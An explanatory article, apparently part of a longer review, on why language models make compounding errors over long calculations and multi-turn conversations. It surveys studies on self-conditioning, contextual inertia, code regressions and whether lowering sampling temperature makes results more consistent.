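In Zhao's test, models were given a starting number and two lists, and had to repeatedly multiply by an entry from the first list and add an entry from the second. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems of each length eight times.

At T = 1, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. If the error rate per step were constant, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than this prediction.

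The pattern hardly depended on the decoding settings. In a second set of 100 problems, doubling the task from 24 to 48 steps lowered success on the first 24 steps by 14.0 percentage points at T = 1 and by 12.8 points at the developer's recommended settings (a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20). At the recommended settings, the failure rate over steps 19–24 rose from 1.8% in the 24-step task to 13.4% in the 48-step task, or from about 0.3% to 2.4% per step.

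Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps, and longer lists accounted for about half of that loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25–48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly the short-task level. Splitting a long calculation can therefore help if something checks the intermediate value.

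Other controlled tests also found rising error rates. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long structured outputs, used accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict accuracy at greater lengths, assuming a constant error rate. Measured accuracy mostly fell faster than predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. At each step of a repetitive task, the network should use only a few tokens from the context, but it also gives slight weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors are correlated, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the model picks a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The formula they derived has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise level v and one for the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. With two directions, it reduces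 to

accuracy = 1 − exp[−1/(v × c²)]

where c is the length of the task. If v is 1/10,000, the formula gives 63% at a length of 100. The table compares it with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at that length:

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

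Accuracy stays nearly perfect at first and then drops quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks and three reasoning models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in nearly every case, and much better than a formula with a constant error rate. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula also fitted this task when the prompt specified one method.

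Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued from theory in *Faith and Fate* that models of this type may be too limited for problems that apply the same operation many times, because errors escalate. Raju and Netrapalli found the same decline even when the prompt spelled out the whole algorithm, which suggests that the errors come from noisy execution rather than an inability to reason. With a prompt that labelled each digit with its position, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better at long multiplication than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

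Writing out a token at each step can keep small errors in the logits from carrying over to the next step. If the logits are slightly off but the model still outputs "7", the context contains an exact 7, and the next step starts without that error. Greedy decoding gives this protection whenever the right token is the most probable. Sampling gives nearly as much protection when the right token has almost all the probability, and less when it is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Neither method helps once noise has made a wrong token the most probable.

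### Exposure bias

Errors can also compound because of how language models are trained. A model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. During this training, the context is always the real text, even where the model would have chosen a different token. When the model writes an answer, the context includes its own tokens, mistakes included, and it may have seen few texts like that. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

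In the worst case, a model's first mistake leads it into unfamiliar text, and it gets every remaining step wrong. If the probability of a first mistake is 0.001 per step, the model makes 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated. As long as a first mistake remains unlikely, doubling the length roughly quadruples the total. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured accumulated errors in language models that are now very old and found that these errors can grow at nearly this quadratic rate. Sampling methods had less exposure bias than greedy decoding and beam search, which fits GPT-2's tendency to repeat itself endlessly under those two methods.

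A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives a version of LeCun's argument in which the context looks less like the training text the longer a model writes, and the training text may have no examples of how to continue well. The commenter expects some abilities, such as grammar, to last indefinitely, because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct sentences. Scientific work should be harder to sustain, because people rarely publish their wrong turns and how they recovered.

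Reinforcement learning supplies the missing examples of corrections because the model trains on its own text. Ranzato and colleagues, who named exposure bias in 2015, proposed it as a remedy long before developers used it to train reasoning models. An answer that contains an error and its correction gets the same reward as one with no errors, so training makes corrections more likely, even for kinds of problems where nobody has written one down.

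The remedy covers the situations that come up in training. Training at T = 1 gives a model practice in recovering from the errors that occur at that temperature, but a much higher temperature may produce kinds of errors that were rare in training. This training also does not prevent every loss on longer tasks, since both models in Zhao's experiments were reasoning models.

### The tokens where answers branch

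Temperature affects some tokens more than others. Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, such as the second half of a word or the digit that completes a simple sum. A few have high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over several options, and some of these determine what follows, such as which method the model tries.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) builds a model of error on this difference. If k of an answer's n tokens are key tokens with error rate e₁, and the rest have a much lower error rate e₂, then

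P(correct) = (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If an answer of 10,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and every other token has a one-in-a-million chance, the whole answer is correct 81% of the time. An answer twice as long with only 23 key tokens is correct 78% of the time. With a constant error rate per token, it would be correct 66% of the time. The paper argues that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than length, but this is an interpretation of earlier findings, and the numbers here are illustrative.

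In Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats, the top logit typically led the second by about 5.9 at ordinary steps, but the two were almost tied where the outputs split. With a lead of 5.9, the second token is 0.3% as likely as the first at T = 1 and less than 0.001% as likely at T = 0.5, whereas two nearly tied tokens stay about equally likely at any ordinary temperature above zero. Rounding can only flip near-ties, so this comparison doesn't show how common near-ties are or how many of them affect the final answer.

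A lower temperature thus nearly eliminates slips on routine tokens, but at a branch it only favours the option the model already prefers. Consider an answer with 1,000 routine tokens and one branch, where any wrong choice is fatal. A weak model gets each routine token wrong 0.1% of the time at T = 1, and a strong model 0.0001% of the time. At the branch, each gives one option 60% and the other 40%. The table shows how often the whole answer is correct:

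| Model and preferred option at the branch | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, prefers the right option | 22% | 69% | 100% |
| Weak model, prefers the wrong option | 15% | 31% | 0% |
| Strong model, prefers the right option | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Strong model, prefers the wrong option | 40% | 31% | 0% |

For the weak model, a temperature of 0.5 is better than 1 in both cases because it removes the routine slips. The strong model makes almost none, so a lower temperature helps only if the correct choice at the branch is the more likely one. This may be why Song and colleagues saw the scores of small, old models drop so much on programming tasks with sampling, while temperature often has little effect on the average score of stronger models.

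### Why longer answers are not less noisy

Random errors would average out over a long answer, as they do over a long benchmark, if the steps were independent. For example, if an answer's score is the share of its steps that are correct, and each step is correct 90% of the time, the score has a standard deviation between attempts of 3 percentage points with 100 independent steps and less than 1 point with 1,000.

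An early branch removes the reduction in spread that comes from averaging over more steps. If one choice near the start leads to an answer that is entirely right 90% of the time and entirely wrong 10% of the time, the average score is still 90%, but the standard deviation is 30 points at any length. If the steps are only partly dependent, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two, the standard deviation barely falls with length, from 16.6 points at 100 steps to 16.5 at 1,000, because the later steps mostly repeat the result of the early choice.

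Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so the variance of the score depends on the success probability q and not directly on the length of the reasoning. To average out the effect of an early choice, the evaluator needs to generate new answers in which that choice is sampled again. Averaging ten such answers would reduce the 30 points to about 9.5.

Early differences also carry forward when an agent acts on its text. Hydari and Iqbal describe a loop in which software turns the model's output into an action, and the result of that action becomes part of the next context. For example, a different token can lead a coding agent to open a different file, which changes everything it reads afterwards.

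### The snowballing study

The first token of an early chatbot's answer often determined its conclusion. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered "yes" or "no" immediately and then justified it. When asked about 9,677, which is prime, GPT-4 said it wasn't and gave the false factorisation 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

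Error rates stayed high when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.6 and 0.9. They reasoned that top-k and top-p wouldn't help either, because truncation makes the model even more likely to begin with its most probable answer. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering reduced errors much more, but didn't eliminate them.

Reasoning models now work through a question by default before they reply, so the first token of the reply no longer has to determine an answer that the model hasn't worked out. They can still make an error early in their working, but they may have thousands of tokens in which to detect it before they answer.

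## How models build on their own earlier mistakes

A mistake in one answer can affect later ones. Many chat systems discard a model's reasoning after each turn but keep its reply, so the model starts the next turn with the mistaken conclusion but not the reasoning that led to it.

The model may carry the mistake forward, as with the baker's rolls, where a wrong count led to a wrong price. A mistake can also make new mistakes more likely, even at steps that don't depend on it. Researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

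Ordinary transcripts are poor evidence of self-conditioning because mistakes also cluster in hard conversations, as may have happened in the clinical benchmark described earlier. To isolate the effect, an experimenter has to change the earlier answers and keep everything else the same.

### Rewriting the history

Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task. The prompt lists 100 five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

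A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so the measure includes only new mistakes. For example, a model that replied 90 to "alarm" and 59 to "coach" would get the first turn wrong and the second right.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its conversations. By the compounding formula, a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. In the test, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversations went on.

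To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn comes from the length of the context. Any further loss as the share of wrong replies rises comes from those errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Larger models lost much less accuracy over long histories, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell when the history contained errors, so greater size didn't eliminate self-conditioning.

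One possible explanation is that a model first learns to write the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong totals probably continues with another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including this one. Sinha and colleagues suggested this explanation but didn't test it.

Feedback of this kind could cause an early mistake to lead to many later ones. Suppose the chance of a mistake in each turn is 2% plus half the share of earlier turns that were wrong. A model that gets the first turn right then makes about 3.5 mistakes in 100 turns on average, while one that gets it wrong makes about 15. A mistake at turn 50 leads to only about 0.4 extra mistakes later, because it changes the share much less. Two conversations with the same model and settings could therefore turn out very differently because of one early draw. These numbers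 are invented, and the experiment varied how many earlier replies were wrong but not where they occurred. Real models may react more strongly to recent mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues mostly used the settings that developers recommend, such as a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen3 with thinking turned off. In an appendix, they report that the trends stayed the same when they repeated the tests of model size and number of turns at a temperature of zero. Accuracy can therefore decline over a conversation even without random sampling. They did not repeat the tests with rewritten histories, so their results don't show whether a lower temperature weakens self-conditioning.

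### Long context and wrong context

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used an even simpler task to separate the effects of a long history from those of one that contains mistakes. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off and a temperature of zero, processed 400 records one at a time. Each reply had to include a count of the records so far, along with details such as the sum of two numbers in the record. All the replies stayed in the context.

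Over 20 sequences of records, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong, so a long history alone did not cause errors. Serval then altered one reply, at about step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 sequences, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. A single wrong value can therefore persist under greedy decoding, even though every record is still in the context and the model could in principle recount them.

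Those later counts would all be correct by the measure in the running-total experiment, because each is one more than the last. The model carried the planted mistake forward but made no new ones. This is a mild test of self-conditioning, because only one of about 100 replies was wrong and adding 1 is a very easy step. Serval also points out that the task required the model to carry the previous value forward.

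Irrelevant text caused more errors than prompt length did. When a block of unrelated text came before each new record, the model miscounted in all 20 sequences. The added text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and the model had handled much longer prompts without error late in the sequences without this text.

Length did affect how well the model recognised codes it had seen before, which was another part of the task. Its error rate on this part rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Some of this increase came from harder questions, since a code can reappear after a gap of 300 steps only late in a sequence. A long context is thus a problem when the model has to find something far back, while earlier mistakes in the context are a problem when it has to continue from its last reply.

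### Carried-over errors in real conversations

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 answered the users' messages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply showed "context pollution", meaning errors, invented facts or habits of style carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14%), in 59 of the 150 conversations.

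Three categories made up 96 of these turns. In 39, the model kept using the approach from an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else. In 30, it reused incorrect code, and in 27, it repeated a false claim.

For these 96 turns, Huang and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, Wikipedia passages or code snippets, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new replies. In one, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", so it evidently treated the filler as its own words.

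The fall from 96 flagged turns to zero probably overstates the effect of the earlier replies. Huang and colleagues chose these turns because the judge had flagged them, and they report no rerun with the original history. GPT-5.2's replies vary between attempts, so some of the problems would have disappeared anyway. If 60% of the turns had been flagged again with the original history, the filler would account for 60 percentage points of the drop and chance for the other 40. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because even if each turn had only a 5% chance of being flagged again, the probability of no flags across all 96 would be less than 1%.

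A more serious problem is that Huang and colleagues don't specify which history the judge was shown in the rerun. The judge was told to look for errors that had spread from earlier replies. If it was shown random Wikipedia passages instead of those replies, it had almost no earlier errors to trace, and the count would have been near zero whatever the model wrote. A fair comparison would regenerate each turn once with the original history and once with the Wikipedia passages, and show the judge the original conversation both times.

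Mathematics problems can be scored without such a judge because each has a known answer. Huang and colleagues tested models on 103 GSM8K problems that Laban and colleagues had split across several messages. Accuracy partly recovered when the prompt omitted the models' earlier replies.

In one problem, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree and sells them. Qwen3-4B assumed, before it had the other details, that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across, and calculated its volume as 44.2 cubic feet instead of 43.6. The invented width would have cancelled out later, but the calculation error didn't. The model carried it into its counts of 16.3 logs and 81.5 planks and reached a final answer of $97.80 instead of the correct $96. The model got $96 when its earlier replies were hidden.

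### Contextual inertia

An earlier reply can mislead a model even if it was right at the time. In another of the split problems, GPT-5.2 correctly worked out how much tea four students had drunk. When the next message added 16 more students, the model restarted the calculation with only the new group and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12.

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, in which a model sticks to its earlier reasoning after the user has added or corrected information. They call this contextual inertia, and measured it by having GPT-4o rate whether the logic and steps of the final answer had a weak, moderate or strong resemblance to those of the previous reply. Most resemblances were rated strong, and the ratings had a similar distribution whether the final answer was right or wrong.

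Chen and colleagues conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning indiscriminately. But a strong resemblance between earlier and later replies isn't harmful in itself, since two correct answers to nearly the same problem should look alike. Chen and colleagues also sorted the conversations by the final result, not by the quality of the earlier replies. If a model rejected a bad reply and then succeeded, the conversation went into the "right" group, which could hide some of the model's ability to tell good reasoning from bad.

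They also had GPT-4o assign a cause to each failure. It attributed 70–90% of them to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. However, Chen and colleagues included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information in one message. This excluded many problems that the model would have failed anyway, so earlier replies probably cause a smaller share of failures in ordinary use. GPT-4o also assigned the causes from transcripts, which is weaker evidence than changing the replies and observing the result.

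### Programs that stop working

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested whether later changes break code that used to work, which programmers call a regression. They gave six models 542 short Python tasks and then asked for seven changes in a fixed order. The changes began with input checks and support for more kinds of input, and later included logging and a faster algorithm. After every turn, the researchers ran the benchmark's original tests, adapting only the way the tests called the code. The table shows the average share of tests passed:

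| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 57.9% |

The models passed fewer tests at the end than at the beginning on 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model. These losses occurred at temperature zero, so they didn't require random sampling. Ma and colleagues conclude that models rarely restore lost behaviour, but two models recovered, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B from 24.7% at turn 3 to 56.8% at turn 6 and Qwen3-32B from 49.5% to 66.5%.

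Four of the researchers labelled 384 failures and attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and only 21.1% to the model losing track of an earlier requirement. The most common single fault was a new check that rejected valid input. This is a new mistake when it first appears, and the model builds on it only if later versions keep the faulty check. Every task received the same seven requests, whether or not they suited it, which may also have caused some conflicts.

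### Hiding or replacing earlier replies

The most direct remedy is to keep the mistakes out of the context. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate running total for longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. The method suits this task because the latest total already includes everything before it. It can't correct that total if it is already wrong, and it fails when the user refers to a turn the model no longer sees.

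On 350 real conversations, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare replies written with the full history and replies written with less. They treated a shorter history as comparable if the replies were not significantly worse or were behind by only a small margin. The table shows for how many of the four models this was true:

| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality | Staying on topic |
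|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 | 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages without replies | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Summaries and the last exchange did well with about an eighth of the context, partly because 36.4% of users' later messages were new requests that needed no history. Summaries also led to shorter, more focused replies. They fail when a user asks about a detail the summary left out, for example by writing "the second one is not working". A summary can also preserve a false claim.

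The histories in this comparison came from the original conversations, so the earlier replies given to each model were mostly written by another model. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, two of the open models gave better answers without those replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, distinguish tests with fixed histories from live conversations, in which each reply affects what the user writes next. A fixed history lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it can't show whether a user would have noticed and corrected the model's mistake.

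### Restating what is correct

Another approach is to leave the mistakes in the context and add the right information. When Serval included the last correct count in every message after the planted error, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 sequences.

The reminder also helped when irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps with the unrelated block before each record, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 sequences without a reminder and in none with one. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, and the count went wrong in 19 sequences.

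A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 sequences that received one, five never returned to the right count, and another four recovered but then went wrong again. The method also depends on knowing the right value, which Serval supplied from outside. A real system would need its own trustworthy record.

Ma and colleagues tried a recap that listed the earlier change requests before each new one. They compared it with a rollback method, in which software runs the tests after every turn. If the score has dropped, the model receives its last working program and one chance to make the change again. The table shows the share of tests passed at the first and last turns:

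| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% → 75.8% | 76.1% → 31.6% |
| Recap | 91.2% → 80.1% | 76.1% → 35.8% |
| Rollback | 91.1% → 87.9% | 76.1% → 47.3% |
| Both | 90.5% → 87.0% | 76.1% → 42.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's final score was 4.3 points higher with the recap than with no remedy, but 3.6 points of that gap were already there at the first turn, before the remedies start. Ma and colleagues attribute this early gap to differences between runs of the hosted model at temperature zero. From first to last turn, the score fell by 11.8 points with no remedy, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with rollback. The recap repeats the requirements, which does little when the main difficulty is combining them.

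Rollback has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same tests that determine the score. A developer without tests for the old behaviour wouldn't know when to roll back. Even with the tests, Llama-3.1-8B finished 29 points below its starting score, because one retry often wasn't enough.

### Thinking and self-checking

Thinking before each reply was the most effective remedy in the running-total experiment. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each time, and their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

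Ignoring earlier answers works when the user's messages contain everything needed to start again, but it is much less practical when the task is to revise a program or a draft. This may be why reasoning models still built on their mistakes in other studies. The judge flagged 14% of GPT-5.2's turns at medium reasoning effort, and Qwen3-4B carried the wrong tree volume forward with thinking turned on. In the programming study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B ended below both Qwen models of the same size.

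Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still got worse as the share of errors in their history rose. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning from the context, the models stopped reasoning, because they copied the format of their previous replies.

Sinha and colleagues tested self-checking by telling models to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. The checks helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but they filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

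Sampling several replies in each turn and taking the most common one helped only slightly. All the samples follow the same history, so if earlier errors make a particular wrong answer likely, that answer can be the most common one.

### Training on multi-turn tasks

Chen and colleagues trained models to rely less on bad replies. They collected conversations in which a model did worse than when it received the whole problem in one message, and then used reinforcement learning on the final answer. The reward is

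reward = correctness + (1/G) × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and G is the number of answers the model writes for each conversation. P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities that the original model would give to the answer's n tokens if it had seen the problem in one message. The second term therefore favours answers like those the original model would write without the confusing conversation.

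The training used only mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy before and after, first when the user added information over several turns and then when the user corrected false information:

| Model | Maths, added | Code, added | Maths, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49% → 72% | 22% → 26% | 60% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% → 86% | 31% → 35% | 67% → 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% → 90% | 37% → 55% | 81% → 90% |
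| Llama-3.2-3B | 47% → 65% | 14% → 21% | 59% → 64% |

After training, final answers resembled the previous reply less in conversations the original model had got wrong, but still closely in those it had got right. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. With a reward for correctness alone, Qwen3-4B reached 84%, 47% and 88% on the three tests. Training a model to imitate correct single-message answers was less reliable and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on corrected problems from 59% to 52%.

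The method can't teach a model to solve a problem it fails even when one message contains all the information. It also requires conversations that someone can rewrite as a single complete request. That is easy for a mathematics problem that the researchers split up themselves, but harder for a long exchange in which the user works out what they want along the way.

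## Whether a lower temperature makes conversations more consistent

If one bad reply can spoil the rest of a conversation, making replies less random might give steadier results. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, as part of a larger study of how models perform when a user gives instructions bit by bit. The study won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

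### Splitting an instruction into turns

Laban and colleagues took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together give the same information. One GSM8K problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that the fight is with his sister, then how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and how fast they melt.

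A model that answers after the fourth message would reasonably say three hours. The last message changes the answer to five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12. The model then has to abandon an answer that was correct given the first four messages.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has access to all the pieces of information and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it. GPT-4o-mini also decides whether each reply contains an answer and extracts that answer for grading. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or there are no pieces left to reveal. The tested model is not told that the information will arrive in pieces.

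Laban and colleagues compared these conversations with the original instruction in a single message. As a control, they put all the pieces into one message as a list. If splitting and rewording had lost information, scores on the list would have been lower too.

The main experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions from six tasks: programming, database queries, calls to software tools, mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries with citations. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format at T = 1, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores:

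| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower in conversations than with the original instruction, but only 5% lower with the list. The 5% slightly understates the loss from using the list, because Laban and colleagues kept only instructions for which the list reached at least 80% of the original score in preliminary runs. Even so, that loss is far too small to explain the 39% drop in conversations.

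The scoring also favoured conversations. The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains that a conversation gets the score of its best answer, so a model given a task in five pieces has up to five chances. A real user often wouldn't know which of five answers to trust.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused a large drop for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These models are all old, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to current ones.

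### Best and worst runs

Laban and colleagues also measured how much scores varied across ten runs of the same instruction. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores the model's aptitude, an estimate of how it does when things go well. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They calculated both for each instruction, then averaged each measure across instructions.

In conversations, aptitude was 16% lower than with the original instruction, while unreliability was 112% higher. Averaging the published results for the 15 models gives these approximate values:

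| Measure | Original instruction | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile (aptitude) | 76 | 65 |
| 10th percentile | 53 | 15 |
| Gap (unreliability) | 24 | 50 |

Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep their ability in a conversation but become much less reliable. If so, reducing randomness could recover much of the loss.

### The temperature experiment

To find out, they ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0, using ten instructions from each of the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. They increased the number of runs to 20 per instruction and also varied the temperature of the simulated user. The table shows unreliability:

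| Format | GPT-4o-mini, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 | GPT-4o, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 20.2 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| Conversation, user at T = 1 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| Conversation, user at T = 0 | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 |

With a single message, lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's unreliability by more than half and GPT-4o's by 84%. In conversations with the simulated user at T = 1, the same change reduced GPT-4o's unreliability by less than a quarter and didn't reduce GPT-4o-mini's. Even with both the model and the simulated user at T = 0, about 30 points of unreliability remained.

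Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 for both the simulated user and the assistant reduced unreliability by 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 28% for GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues' conclusion that lowering the temperature is ineffective in conversations is therefore a little too strong for this case. However, a developer can't lower the temperature of a human user, so the row with the user at T = 1 is closer to real use.

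The experiment also used only 40 instructions, so a value near 40 has a standard error of about 8 points from the choice of instructions. Using the same instructions at every temperature cancels some of that error, but GPT-4o's drop of about 9 points could still be partly due to chance. The results rule out an improvement in conversations as large as the one GPT-4o showed with single messages, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

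The table doesn't show whether the lower temperature changed how often the models succeeded. A model that failed every time would have an unreliability of zero.

### How one early difference spreads

Laban and colleagues attribute the result to differences that accumulate over turns. Two runs have limited room to diverge in a single message. In a conversation, one different token in an early reply can change what the user writes next, and both then become part of the context for every later turn. Rounding differences can cause this even at temperature zero.

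A difference in the text matters only if it changes the result. The tests of server load on GSM8K showed that it usually doesn't when a mathematics problem is complete. An incomplete problem gives the model more choices that can change the result, such as whether to ask a question or guess the missing facts. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 for conversations in which the model first answered during the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 for those in which it waited until the last fifth.

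That comparison mixes different instructions, and a model may guess early more often on problems that are hard for other reasons. Laban and colleagues' analysis of reply length is better evidence because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. They ranked the ten runs by average reply length. On programming, the two runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3, and the two with the longest averaged 42.5. Shorter replies went with higher scores on five of the six tasks, but the sixth, tool calls, showed the opposite. They suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said.

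Early differences between runs could plausibly cause most of the spread, but the temperature experiment doesn't test this directly. An experimenter could test it by copying the first two turns of one conversation into all 20 runs and letting each run continue from there. If the explanation is right, the spread should shrink sharply.

### The simulated user as a source of randomness

For GPT-4o-mini, the user's temperature mattered more than the model's. With the model at T = 0, lowering the user's temperature from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 51.0 to 30.5. For GPT-4o, the same change lowered it only slightly, from 31.8 to 29.7.

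A simulated user can vary both the wording of its messages and the order in which it reveals the pieces of a question. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found that across 15 conversations about one question, their simulated user at T = 1 expressed the clue that a population figure came from the 2010 census in 11 different ways. Each wording gave the model a different context, even though the information was the same.

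Studies that compare models usually keep the simulator the same. *MAIGO* (2026), which trains models to handle split instructions better, evaluates every model with the same simulated user, prompts, instruction pieces and maximum number of turns. This makes the comparison fair on average, but the models still don't receive identical messages, and they shouldn't if the user is supposed to respond to what they write.

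To separate the two sources of variance, an evaluator can write several fixed sets of user messages for an instruction and run the model several times on each. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with half of the sets and 30% of the time with the other half. Its overall success probability is 0.6, so the variance of a single mark is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between the sets account for 0.09 of this, and the model's own variation accounts for the other 0.15. Lowering the model's temperature can directly reduce only the 0.15. A drawback of this design is that the model can't get answers to its questions, because the user messages are fixed.

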